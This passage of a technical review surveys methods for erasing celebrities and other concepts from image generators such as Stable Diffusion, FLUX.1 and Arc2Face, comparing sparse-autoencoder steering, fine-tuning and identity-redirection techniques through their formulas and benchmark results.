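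The autoencoder's copies of embeddings are never perfect, so using them for every prompt would slightly change every picture. Tian and colleagues therefore compare the edited copy with the original embedding. Suppressing features that a prompt doesn't use changes little, so a large difference suggests that the prompt names a target. For all other prompts, the software uses the original embedding.

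When the method erased 50 celebrities at once, the celebrity detector recognised none of them. It recognised 100 retained celebrities in 89.12% of pictures, the same rate as with the unedited model. With MACE, the rates were 3.29% for erased celebrities and 84.64% for retained ones. The conditions were favourable for retained celebrities, because their names were in the training texts and on the lists used to exclude features. A test with 10,000 prompts from real users is more convincing because the prompts were not used in training. The method's pictures differed from the original model's by an FID of only 0.91, compared with 11.10 for MACE.

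Excluding shared features works only if the target has some features of its own. *SAEmnesia* describes another problem, feature splitting, in which the autoencoder spreads one concept over many features and a developer has to find and suppress them all. It labels concepts during training and binds each one to a single feature. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets a concept keep many features but adds a training term that gives different concepts different patterns of activity.

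### Editing the image network or the text encoder

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of one cross-attention block inside the image network, using vectors from every patch of the picture and every denoising step. The features for dogs included ears and paws, and a developer can inspect such features before deciding whether to suppress them.

To choose features for a concept $c$, they compare a feature's share of all activation in pictures with the concept and in pictures without it:

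$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{c}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{c}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\neg c}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg c}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{c}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ in pictures with the concept, and $\mu_i^{\neg c}$ is its average in pictures without it, both at one denoising step. A feature that accounts for 5% of the activation in pictures of dogs and 0.5% elsewhere scores 0.045. During generation, the software multiplies the activations of the top-scoring features by $\gamma\mu_i^{c}$, where $\gamma$ is negative. With $\gamma = -1$ and $\mu_i^{c} = 2$, an activation of 3 becomes −6. The software does this only where the activation is above the feature's overall average, so most patches of an unrelated picture should not change.

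Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on styles, objects and nudity, but not on named people. After they erased an object, a classifier still recognised it in about 21% of pictures and recognised the other objects in 95%. ESD scored 8% and 56% on the same test, so SAeUron erased the target less thoroughly but did much less damage to other objects. Cywiński and Deja also report that SAeUron works less well when a developer wants to keep concepts similar to the target, which is usually the case with faces.

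Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, edit the text encoder instead. They encode a short description of the unwanted concept, $x_C$, and add a negative multiple of its features to the embedding $x$ of every prompt:

$$x' = x + W_{dec}\big(\lambda\,\text{Enc}(x_C)\big)$$

With $\lambda = -0.5$, the share of risky prompts that produced nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. Since $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the prompt, a request for a landscape gets the same subtraction as a request for a nude. This did little visible harm in a small study, where 22 people compared harmless pictures from the original and steered models and preferred each about equally often. But Kim and Ghadiyaram note that stronger steering can change the identity of things in the picture. Their tests cover nudity, violence and visual styles, but not named people.

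Editing the text encoder is simpler because it happens once per prompt instead of at every denoising step. The same autoencoder can also work with any generator that uses the same text encoder. But edits to the image network can respond to what is forming in the picture, whatever words produced it.

Suppressing features can also damage the image. In tests on objects, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, 2026) found that sparse features detected and located concepts well, but that changing the features often produced internal vectors unlike any the model normally handles, with severe visual flaws. They got much cleaner results when they used the features only for detection and replaced the affected activations. A negative activation such as −6 is likely to cause such problems, because the autoencoder's features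 are normally zero or positive.

### Measuring the likeness before removing it

*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh et al., 2026) introduces Counterfactual Feature Steering (CFS), which aims to stop a model from depicting a person without degrading its depictions of people who resemble them. CFS edits the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. It measures how strongly each token points towards the target and removes at most that amount.

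They train one autoencoder, which takes about two hours, and reuse it for every target. For each target they divide a collection of prompts into those that name the person and those that don't. At every token position $t$ they record the average activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature in both groups, marked $f$ for "forget" and $r$ for "retain". The score of feature $i$ is

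$$S_i = \frac{\text{avg}_t\big(\mu_{ti}^{f} - \lambda_r\,\mu_{ti}^{r}\big)}{\text{avg}_t\big(\sigma_{ti}^{f} + \sigma_{ti}^{r}\big) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high score goes to features that respond strongly and steadily to prompts about the target. The penalty $\lambda_r$ lowers the score of features that also respond to other people. Shivam and colleagues set it to 0.1 and keep the 48 features with the highest scores.

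The penalty is weak at $\lambda_r = 0.1$. Suppose one feature responds to the target's name, with an average of 2 in prompts that contain it and 0.1 in the rest, while another responds to the word "portrait" and averages 3 in both groups. If the standard deviations add up to 1 in each case, the name feature scores 1.99 and the portrait feature 2.7. The next step subtracts one average from the other, which cancels out the portrait feature, but that feature still takes a place on the list. This probably explains why, in a test on Elon Musk, keeping only 20 features had no measurable effect at $\lambda_r = 0.1$ but worked well at $\lambda_r = 1$. With 48 features, the penalty made little difference.

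The target direction at each position is the difference between the two averages, with every feature outside the chosen 48 set to zero, rescaled to length 1:

$$d_t = \mu_t^{f} - \mu_t^{r}, \qquad \hat{d}_t = \frac{d_t}{\lVert d_t \rVert}$$

For a new prompt, the software encodes each token as $z_t$, measures its alignment $\alpha_t$ with that direction, and subtracts a share $s$ of it, between 0 and 1:

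$$\alpha_t = \max\big((z_t - \mu_t^{r})\cdot\hat{d}_t,\;0\big), \qquad z_t' = z_t - s\,\alpha_t\,\hat{d}_t$$

For example, take a code with only two features and a target direction of (1, 0). The table gives each code as its distance from the retained average $\mu_t^{r}$ and compares CFS at full strength with the subtraction of a fixed amount:

| Token from a prompt about | Code | Alignment | After CFS | After subtracting a fixed 3 |
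|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | (3, 4) | 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| A neighbour | (−1, 2) | 0 | (−1, 2) | (−4, 2) |
| A closer lookalike | (1, 2) | 1 | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |

Both methods remove the target's component. The fixed subtraction also moves the neighbour far from its original position, while CFS leaves it unchanged. The lookalike is partly aligned with the target, so CFS changes it too, but only by 1.

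If a token's alignment is positive, the edit leaves $(1-s)\alpha_t$ of it, so the code cannot overshoot the retained average along this direction. At $s = 1$ the result is the closest possible code with no positive alignment. Shivam and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the code, so neighbours' pictures may still change. CASteer's clipping rule is very similar, but at its usual strength it reverses the component, and it measures from zero instead of from the average for other people.

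The last step converts the change back into the text encoder's own vectors:

$$h_t' = h_t - s\,\alpha_t\,W_{dec}\,\hat{d}_t$$

The software keeps the original vector $h_t$ and adds only the change to it, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't affect the picture. A token with no alignment stays unchanged, without the separate check that Tian and colleagues need.

CFS stores about 925 kilobytes of statistics for each target. Generating an image took 9.50 seconds with CFS and 9.52 seconds without it, a negligible difference. In the same test, SAeUron took 15.75 seconds, a much larger slowdown than the 1.92% that Cywiński and Deja reported. Shivam and colleagues intend CFS for hosted services, where users can't switch it off.

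### Scoring erasure and damage together

Shivam and colleagues drew on 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities and chose eight targets: politicians Joe Biden and Barack Obama, technology executives Bill Gates and Elon Musk, footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and actors Scarlett Johansson and Bradley Cooper. Each target had four neighbours; Musk's were Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Tim Cook. The test also included nine generic prompts, such as "businessman".

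They designed the Adjacency-Weighted Unlearning Score (AWUS) to reward erasure and penalise collateral damage in one number. If $C_0$ is the CLIP score of a prompt's picture before the edit and $C_s$ the score afterwards, then

$$\delta = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{C_0 - C_s}{|C_0| + \varepsilon}\right), \qquad \text{AWUS} = \text{avg}_{\text{target}}(\delta) - \text{avg}_{\text{others}}(\delta)$$

If the target's CLIP score falls from 0.30 to 0.21, a drop of 30%, and the scores of the other prompts fall by 1% on average, AWUS is 0.29.

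FaceAWUS uses the change in the face instead of the drop in CLIP score. This change is 1 minus the ArcFace similarity between the pictures before and after the edit. FaceAWUS subtracts the average change for neighbours from the average change for targets and leaves out the generic prompts. The third measure, LPIPS-gap, does the same for the whole picture but includes the generic prompts again. It uses a network that estimates how different two images look.

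| Method | AWUS | FaceAWUS | LPIPS-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 0.296 | 0.636 | 0.402 |
| UCE | 0.198 | 0.543 | 0.163 |
| SAeUron | 0.233 | 0.300 | 0.108 |
| ESD | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.051 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.279 | −0.077 | 0.038 |

CFS scores best on all three measures. On FaceAWUS, the measure most relevant to likeness, UCE comes second, ahead of both older sparse-feature methods. Concept Steerers' negative score means it changed the neighbours' faces more than the targets'. SAeUron often left no face that ArcFace could detect.

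The AWUS gap between CFS and Concept Steerers is small because Shivam and colleagues used CFS at full strength but ran methods with adjustable strength, including Concept Steerers, at whichever setting produced their best AWUS. At full strength, Concept Steerers lowered the CLIP score by 47.9% for targets and 44.7% for everyone else, for an AWUS of 0.032. CFS lowered it by 30.6% for targets and 1.1% for everyone else, so by this measure it erases targets less but does far less damage to depictions of other people.

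AWUS can hide damage to lookalikes, because it averages them with generic prompts that are easier to preserve. Another experiment shows this weakness. Shivam and colleagues applied the same measured projection directly to the text encoder's vectors, without an autoencoder:

| | With the autoencoder | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the target's CLIP score | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| AWUS | 0.381 | 0.391 |
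| Neighbours' face similarity to the original pictures | 0.848 | 0.722 |

The version without the autoencoder has a better AWUS, although it changes the neighbours' faces more. Measuring the alignment seems to account for most of the erasure, while the sparse features mainly protect other people. The two hours of training may not be worthwhile for a developer who only needs to erase the target.

### What happened to the faces

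In a separate test with matched prompts and starting noise, the average ArcFace similarity between faces before and after the edit was 0.160 for targets and 0.760 for neighbours. The difference is large, but the sample was small. The averages cover only the pictures in which the software found a face, 38 of targets and 56 of neighbours (out of about 48 and 58, judging by the detection rates). It found no face in 20.8% of the target pictures and 3.4% of the neighbour pictures, so CFS doesn't reliably replace the target with an ordinary stranger.

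The comparison faces were the model's own earlier pictures, not photographs of the real people. A low score therefore shows that the face changed, but a viewer might still recognise Obama in the new one. Pictures from the unedited model also vary. When Shivam and colleagues compared its pictures of the same person across three prompt templates, the similarity was mostly between 0.45 and 0.66, but only about 0.15 for one or more people. For anyone the model draws that inconsistently, a score of 0.160 after erasure is weak evidence that the erasure had any effect.

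Everyday pictures changed only slightly, with FID rising from 15.71 to 16.11 and the CLIP score falling from 27.39 to 26.95 over 10,000 captions. Shivam and colleagues chose the layer and the number of features from tests on Musk, one of the eight targets, so the settings may suit some targets better than others.

CFS can respond to descriptions that avoid a person's name. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% as much alignment with the target direction as Musk's name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%. These figures suggest that the model partly relies on features outside that direction to link the descriptions to Musk. They don't measure how much of his likeness remains after editing, because at full strength the software removes all the alignment it measures. In one published example, CFS removed Musk's likeness from a portrait of "the CEO of Tesla", but a single image can't show how often this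 works. Because CFS responds to such descriptions, it might affect harmless prompts about his companies.

The four test neighbours for Barack Obama were Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln, which leaves out a harder case, Michelle Obama. Shivam and colleagues compared the vectors for 100 names in the text encoder's ninth layer and found that hers was the closest to his, with a cosine similarity of 0.574. Biden's was second at 0.394.

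## Newer image models that process text and image together

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and closely related models use separate cross-attention layers to pass information from the prompt to the image. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, have no such layers. They are diffusion transformers, which cut the latent into patches, turn each patch into a token, and process these image tokens together with the text tokens in a long stack of similar blocks. Research on erasure "has struggled to keep pace" with this change, according to *GEM*, which presents an erasure method for the newer models.

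There is little evidence on real people for these newer models. Only two of the erasure methods below have results for named celebrities, one on FLUX.1 dev and the other on a smaller model called Z-Image Turbo. Tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and HunyuanImage-3.0 cover only characters, objects, styles, abstract ideas and nudity. None of the experiments covers a generator available only through a company's own service, because outsiders can't access its weights or internal vectors.

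### One attention layer for words and picture

In joint attention, every token supplies a query, a key and a value, whether it comes from the prompt or the picture. With $I$ for image tokens and $T$ for text tokens, the attention weights form a table with four parts:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\begin{bmatrix} Q_I K_I^{T} & Q_I K_T^{T} \\ Q_T K_I^{T} & Q_T K_T^{T} \end{bmatrix}\right)$$

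The upper right part determines how much each patch draws on each word, as cross-attention did in earlier models. The lower left part determines how much each word draws on each patch, so the text vectors change from block to block. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same embedding of "Clinton" from the text encoder. In FLUX.1, only the first block receives the encoder's embedding, and later blocks receive a vector that already contains information about the unfinished picture. A formula like UCE's, which calculates new matrices for a fixed embedding, therefore has a well-defined input only in the first block.

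FLUX.1 dev has 57 blocks of two types, as *FreeFlux* (2025) explains. The first 19 are double-stream blocks, which use separate query, key and value matrices for text and image. The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which use the same matrices for both. A developer can edit the text matrices of a double-stream block without changing its image matrices, but any edit to a shared matrix also changes how the model processes every image patch.

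### Predicting a velocity

The newer models also learn a different quantity, through a method called flow matching. Training mixes a picture $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, and the network learns the direction of that line, its velocity:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - x$$

If a value in the picture is 0.4 and the noise is 1.2, the mixture halfway along the line is 0.8 and the velocity is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Going back half the distance gives 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the original value.

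Erasure methods can adapt fairly easily to models that predict velocities instead of noise. ESD's training target keeps the same form, with velocities replacing the noise predictions. *DVE*, which *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes, needs no training. It calculates the difference between the velocities for the target and an anchor, and corrects the model's velocity only where that velocity points towards the target.

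### Why the older methods struggle

In *EraseAnything*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) adapted several older methods to FLUX.1 dev and tested them on nudity. Across 4,703 risky prompts, a detector found 605 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 506 after ESD. UCE reduced the number to 173, but FID on everyday captions worsened from 21.32 to 30.71. The adaptation may explain part of this. Gao and colleagues found the value matrices too sensitive to edit, so they made every method change queries and keys instead, whereas UCE and MACE normally edit values as well.

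The text encoder causes another problem, because FLUX.1 takes its detailed text embeddings from T5, a Google language model that represents whole sentences better than single words. When Gao and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Methods that use the distance between embeddings to choose which neighbours to protect would therefore choose badly.

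A simple alternative is to find the target's tokens in the prompt and zero out all attention to them. This removes the target if the user spells its name correctly, but Gao and colleagues found that "Nikke" still produced Nike products. Repeating the name could also bring the target back, even when they blocked every copy.

### Fine-tuning FLUX.1

EraseAnything (Gao et al.) trains a low-rank adapter for the query and key matrices that FLUX.1 applies to text in its double-stream blocks. The adapter takes up only 3.57 megabytes per concept. Training alternates between erasing the target and preserving everything else.

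The erasing step combines a version of ESD's loss with a penalty on attention to the target's tokens, much like the penalty in Forget-Me-Not. The software shuffles the words of the prompt during training because the adapter otherwise tends to learn the target word's position instead of the word itself.

The preserving step trains on a few generated pictures and adds a contrastive loss, which compares the attention map of the target word, $F^{un}$, with those of a synonym and several unrelated words:

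$$L_{rsc} = \log \frac{\sum_k \exp(F^{un}\cdot F^{k}/\tau)}{\exp(F^{un}\cdot F^{syn}/\tau)}$$

Gao and colleagues say this should move the target's map away from the synonym's and towards those of the unrelated words, but minimising the formula as printed does the opposite. Either the formula or the explanation seems to have a sign error.

They then erased 50 celebrities from FLUX.1 dev, one at a time, and used a face recogniser they had trained to check those people and 50 others:

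| Losses used in training | Erased people still recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD and generated pictures | 20.5% | 77.9% |
| ESD and attention | 15.3% | 82.1% |
| ESD and contrastive | 16.1% | 85.6% |
| All except ESD | 15.8% | 80.2% |
| All four | 14.9% | 88.5% |

The choice of losses affected the retained people more than the erased ones. After erasing one person from FLUX.1, the full method still left about 14% of pictures recognisable, while MACE left 4.31% after erasing 100 people at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two tests used different recognisers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that faces are harder to erase from FLUX.1.

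EraseAnything also scales poorly. To erase several people, a developer averages the adapters for each person, so with ten people each adapter has a tenth of its original strength. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave merging 100 or more adapters to future research.

### Models with a single stream

Z-Image Turbo, which has six billion parameters, uses the same matrices for text and image throughout. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Z-Erase* that fine-tuning it with ESD or EraseAnything produced pictures of pure noise. Training that weakened a word also changed the matrices the model needed to draw anything.

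Their solution is to apply the change only to text tokens. If $H$ contains the vectors of all the tokens and $S_T$ is a matrix that keeps the text tokens and sets the image tokens to zero, a layer now computes

$$H' = HW + S_T H\,\Delta W$$

In a one-dimensional example with $W = 2$ and $\Delta W = -1.5$, a text token of 1 gives 0.5 instead of 2, while an image token of 1 still gives 2. Applying the change only to text tokens makes older erasure methods usable on Z-Image Turbo, but if the model is published, a user could undo the edit. The software needs $W$ for the image and $W + \Delta W$ for the text, so the original matrix has to stay in the model, and the user could apply it to both.

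Z-Erase also limits how much each training step may harm other content. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_p$ the gradient of a loss that measures changes to the material to preserve. Training moves the parameters against the direction

$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{-g_e\cdot g_p - \varepsilon}{\lVert g_p \rVert^2}\right)$$

Suppose $g_e = (3, -2)$, $g_p = (0, 1)$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Following $g_e$ alone would raise the preservation loss by 2 per unit of step size. The formula gives $\lambda = 1.5$ and $d = (3, -0.5)$, which keeps the full first component but raises the preservation loss by only 0.5. To save time, the software estimates $\lambda$ from how much the preservation loss changed in the previous step. Jiang and colleagues set the tolerance for celebrities at 0.01, ten times the tolerance for nudity.

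Their celebrity test again has 50 people to erase and 50 names to retain. All the methods in the table change only the text tokens:

| Method | Score for erased people (lower is better) | Score for retained names (higher is better) | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.91 | 32.24 | 26.33 |
| ESD-x | 27.66 | 27.20 | 33.15 |
| UCE | 21.91 | 25.70 | 52.28 |
| EraseAnything | 23.25 | 27.36 | 27.86 |
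| MACE | 24.06 | 28.52 | 30.79 |
| Z-Erase | 23.52 | 28.34 | 27.83 |

Jiang and colleagues call the scores classification accuracies, but they are probably CLIP scores. The original model scored 34%, which would be surprisingly low for a real accuracy because the researchers had left out people whom Z-Image Turbo draws badly. CLIP scores would not show how often anyone would still recognise the erased people.

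Z-Erase has the largest gap between retained and erased scores, at 4.82, but MACE's gap is nearly as large, at 4.46. The retained score also fell by 3.90, more than a third of the drop for erased people. Twelve of the 50 retained names belong to fictional characters, including Batman and Snow White, so this average isn't a clean measure of harm to other people.

### Steering FLUX.1 after each block

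*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers FLUX.1's text vectors during generation without changing the model's weights. Its tests cover nudity and other unsafe content, Snoopy, small objects and artistic styles, but no named person.

CASteer steers the output of cross-attention, so SHIFT needed a different place to intervene. Each double-stream block takes a text vector $X$, calculates an update $R$ from the text and the picture, and passes on $X + R$. Let a plus sign mark the values for a prompt with the target and a minus sign those for the same prompt without it. The desired output is $X^- + R^-$. Steering only the update gives

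$$X^{+} + R^{+} - (R^{+} - R^{-}) = X^{+} + R^{-}$$

which still differs from the desired output by $X^+ - X^-$. The information about the target that entered the block passes straight through. Steering the finished output gives

$$(X^{+} + R^{+}) - \big[(X^{+} + R^{+}) - (X^{-} + R^{-})\big] = X^{-} + R^{-}$$

For example, suppose the target prompt has $X^+ = 5$ and $R^+ = 2$, and the neutral prompt has $X^- = 2$ and $R^- = 1$, so their outputs are 7 and 3. Correcting only the update lowers the target output from 7 to 6, while correcting the output itself lowers it to 3, matching the neutral output.

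The result is exact only for the pair of prompts that supplied the difference. The argument also treats each block separately. If the software corrected the update perfectly in every block, the only remaining difference would be the one that entered the first block. Steering the output still worked better in the experiments. Steering the result of joint attention, which is part of the update, lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.01 to 18.57. Steering the block's output lowered it almost as much, to 18.74, and changed other pictures less, with an FID of 40.10 instead of 74.24 for Pikachu and 37.15 instead of 56.43 for an ordinary dog.

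To find the direction for Snoopy, Konovalova and colleagues ran 20 pairs of prompts with and without him. They averaged the differences separately for each block and each text token, and rescaled each average to length 1. They also trained a linear classifier for each block, which separates the two groups of vectors with a flat boundary, or plane. The plane affects only the strength of steering. During generation, each text vector $X_j$ becomes

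$$\tilde{X}_j = X_j - \gamma\,c\,\eta\,v_j, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

and the software then restores its original length. Here $v_j$ is the direction, $\gamma$ is a fixed strength, and $p$ is the classifier's confidence that the target is present. A confidence of 0.2 gives $\eta = 0.25$, while 0.9 gives 9, and the software caps $\eta$ at 20. The gate $c$ is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the target's name, limited to the range from 0 to 0.15. In a version that steered the attention output, using the direction perpendicular to the plane instead of the averaged differences left Snoopy's CLIP score at 23.9, compared with 15.9.

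SHIFT steers all 19 double-stream blocks. Steering only the first few lowered Snoopy's score to 21.7, while steering only the last few left it at 26.2. In FLUX.1 schnell, a distilled version of the model that makes a picture in four steps, steering the first two steps worked as well as steering all four, and steering the last two did almost nothing. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis by Mazur and colleagues in which the text's share of influence fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. Faces might behave differently, since Lu and colleagues found that the details of a particular face appear late, though in a model with many more steps.

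The main test on Snoopy gave these results, where FID compares pictures before and after steering:

| | CLIP score, FLUX.1 schnell | FID, FLUX.1 schnell | CLIP score, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FID, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (target) | 28.01 → 14.38 | 281.33 | 29.19 → 18.80 | 173.49 |
| Mickey Mouse | 26.72 → 25.46 | 72.23 | 26.76 → 26.66 | 37.04 |
| SpongeBob | 27.94 → 27.34 | 74.85 | 28.78 → 28.79 | 20.20 |
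| Pikachu | 27.15 → 27.00 | 54.12 | 27.56 → 27.59 | 12.84 |
| Dog | 24.62 → 24.36 | 64.88 | 24.62 → 24.57 | 18.19 |
| Legislator | 21.89 → 21.28 | 56.63 | 22.50 → 22.51 | 1.58 |

The other pictures still fit their prompts, but on FLUX.1 schnell they changed considerably. That may not matter much for a cartoon character, but a similar change to a picture of a real person could produce a different face, which CLIP might miss.

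SHIFT also worked when the prompt avoided Snoopy's name. The CLIP score for "Charlie Brown's dog" fell from 24.55 to 17.01, and the score for "Schulz's beagle character" fell from 22.40 to 14.15. SHIFT might also work on descriptions of celebrities, but that remains untested.

Small details were harder to remove. At the strongest setting tested, glasses still appeared in 52.2% of pictures, down from 93.2% without steering. The rest of the picture also changed more as the strength increased, so SHIFT would be a poor tool for replacing one face in a group portrait without changing anything else.

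Konovalova and colleagues also erased seven kinds of unsafe content at once, which reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 40.63% to 14.04%. Six of these categories have very similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.886, so the result is weak evidence that SHIFT could erase seven different people at once.

SHIFT takes 8.3 minutes to prepare a concept with 20 pairs of prompts, compared with 48 minutes for EraseAnything. Developers can reuse directions from FLUX.1 schnell on FLUX.1 dev. But a concept based on 135 pairs takes up 243 megabytes, mostly for the classifiers, so a list of 1,000 people at that size would need about 243 gigabytes. Like CFS, SHIFT is meant for hosted services.

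### Where FLUX.1 stores celebrities

If a few blocks contained most of what a model knows about a person, a developer could edit those and leave the rest alone. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for such blocks in FLUX.1 and two other models. For each block, they measured how much a text token $j$ contributes to an image token $i$:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_h \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \Big\rVert$$

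The sum runs over the block's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. Each term multiplies the attention weight by the token's value $v^h_j$ and an output matrix $W^h_o$, so a word scores highly only if it receives attention and contributes substantially.

To check the result, the researchers gave the highest-scoring blocks the text vectors of a neutral prompt, while the other blocks received a prompt such as "Albert Einstein walking in the street". A vision-language model then judged whether the target still appeared. In FLUX.1, replacing the text in a few blocks suppressed celebrities much more than it suppressed animals, which suggests that the model stores information about celebrities in fewer blocks.

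Different celebrities may still depend on the same blocks. Jiang and colleagues tried a related method on Z-Image Turbo, blanking the target's text in the blocks that responded to it most. The score for erased people fell from 33.91 to 24.43, but the score for retained names fell almost as far, from 32.24 to 23.41. Jiang and colleagues argue that a block that responds to one concept also helps draw many others. Blanking a block to erase one celebrity may therefore remove what the model needs to draw famous faces in general.

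## Models that copy a person from a photograph or voice recording

A text-to-image model can draw a person from a name only if its training data linked that name to a face, which is rare for someone who isn't famous. Other generators take a photograph or a few seconds of speech instead of a name and produce new pictures or recordings of the same person, even one who never appeared in the training data. These models are the greater risk for a private individual, and methods that change how a model responds to a word do not protect against them.

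### A face as a list of numbers

Arc2Face is a face generator derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. ArcFace, the recognition network that researchers also use to measure likeness, first turns a photograph into an identity embedding of 512 numbers. Photographs of the same person give similar embeddings. Arc2Face pads the embedding with zeros to 768 numbers, the size of a word's embedding in Stable Diffusion, and inserts it before the last word of the fixed prompt "photo of a person". The text encoder and cross-attention layers then work as usual.

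The prompt uses the same words for everybody, so editing any of them would affect every face. Each photograph of a person also produces a slightly different embedding, so there is no single embedding to erase. Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, adapted UCE, the formula for rewriting key and value matrices, by giving it many embeddings of the target in place of a name. The similarity between the model's pictures of the target and the average embedding of the person's real photographs fell only from 0.78 to 0.59. That is just below 0.6, the level above which two pictures in their photo collection almost always showed the same person.

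ESD relies on the model's prediction for a blank prompt. In Arc2Face, that prediction still describes a generic face, and steering towards it gave unstable and less realistic pictures.

### Replacing one identity with another

PIU, short for Proximity-guided Identity Unlearning, uses another person's face as the anchor. Its training target is ESD's, with the anchor in place of the blank prompt:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_a) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_f) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_a)\big]$$

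Here $c_f$ is the target's encoded identity, $c_a$ is the anchor's, and $\theta^*$ is the set of original parameters. When the erasure strength $\eta$ is 0, the model copies the anchor's prediction, which in practice left much of the target's face visible.

A second loss, with a weight of 10, keeps the predictions for other people close to the original ones. Without it, other people's pictures lost most of their likeness and became more like the anchor. With a weight of 20, too much of the target remained.

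The training signal depends on the difference between the target's face and the anchor's, so the model learns little if the two are nearly identical. If they are too different, training may push the model towards embeddings that don't correspond to any realistic face. PIU therefore picks an anchor at random from people whose average embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the target's.

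Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues decided which layers to train by measuring how much more similar a layer's keys and values are for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of two different people. They chose the cross-attention layers in the four blocks with the largest differences, which hold 4.29% of the model's parameters. Training the whole network lowered the target's similarity score to 0.13 but also lowered everyone else's to 0.29.

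The main test used 50 people from the CelebA-HQ photo collection, erasing each one separately from a fresh copy of the original model. The rival methods in the table include SISS, which treats the person as a set of training pictures and trains the model to predict them badly, and WID, which redirects the target to an anchor but has no loss to protect other people. The selectivity score is the recognition rate for retained people divided by the sum of the target's recognition rate and 0.01, so an unedited model scores about 1 and a perfect edit about 100.

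| Method | Target's similarity to real photographs | Retained people's similarity | Selectivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.28 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 88.96 |

PIU erases the target about as well as WID and does far less damage to the model's depictions of other people. A similarity of 0.31 is roughly what lookalikes would score. When Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues matched each photograph in the collection with its closest neighbour, similar-looking but different people typically scored about 0.25.

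These scores come from ArcFace, which also supplies Arc2Face's input, so training might have changed only the features that ArcFace measures. The researchers therefore scored the pictures again with AdaFace, a separately trained recogniser. It gave 0.31 for the target and 0.71 for retained people, almost the same as before. The retained people were a broad sample of the collection, though, not the target's closest lookalikes.

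### How different the replacement should be

Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, tested lookalikes directly. Tok chose 30 people from CelebA, a larger photo collection, because their nearest neighbours were unusually similar to them. Each person's three nearest neighbours served both as possible anchors and as people to protect, together with three people picked at random.

Tok left Arc2Face's weights alone and trained a small adapter that changes the identity embedding $x$ before the generator receives it:

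$$A(x) = \text{normalize}\big(x + U(Dx)\big)$$

The matrix $D$ reduces the 512 numbers to 8 and $U$ expands them back to 512, which takes only 8,192 parameters. Training moves the target's embeddings towards the anchor and keeps other people's embeddings in place. A generated picture counted as recognised if the right person was the closest match among the seven in the group and the similarity was at least 0.1465. About 1% of pairs of different people would meet that threshold.

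| Anchor | Average similarity to the target | Targets with no recognised pictures | Pictures recognised as the target | Retained people recognised | Anchor's own pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.87 | 9 of 30 | 51.9% | 88.8% | 53.9% |
| Random choice of the three | 0.55 | 20 of 30 | 25.8% | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Second nearest | 0.34 | 28 of 30 | 2.6% | 88.8% | 92.2% |
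| Least similar of the three | 0.29 | 30 of 30 | 0% | 88.9% | 94.3% |

Redirecting to the nearest neighbour left about half of the pictures recognisable as the original person, while redirecting to the least similar of the three left none. AdaFace gave nearly the same result on the same pictures, with complete success for 8 of the 30 people using the nearest neighbour and for all 30 using the least similar. The average for retained people barely changed, but within that group about 80% of the lookalikes' pictures were recognisable, compared with 98% for the people picked at random.

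The nearest neighbour may actually have been the same person. The average similarity was 0.87, far above the 0.6 at which Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues almost always found the same person, while the next neighbour scored only 0.34. The comparison is rough because Tok compared averages over several photographs, which tend to score higher than single photographs. Still, one would expect such a gap if CelebA sometimes lists one person under two labels. Redirecting someone to their own second label would naturally fail. The intermediate result for a random choice also fits this explanation, since a random choice selects the nearest neighbour about a third of the time.

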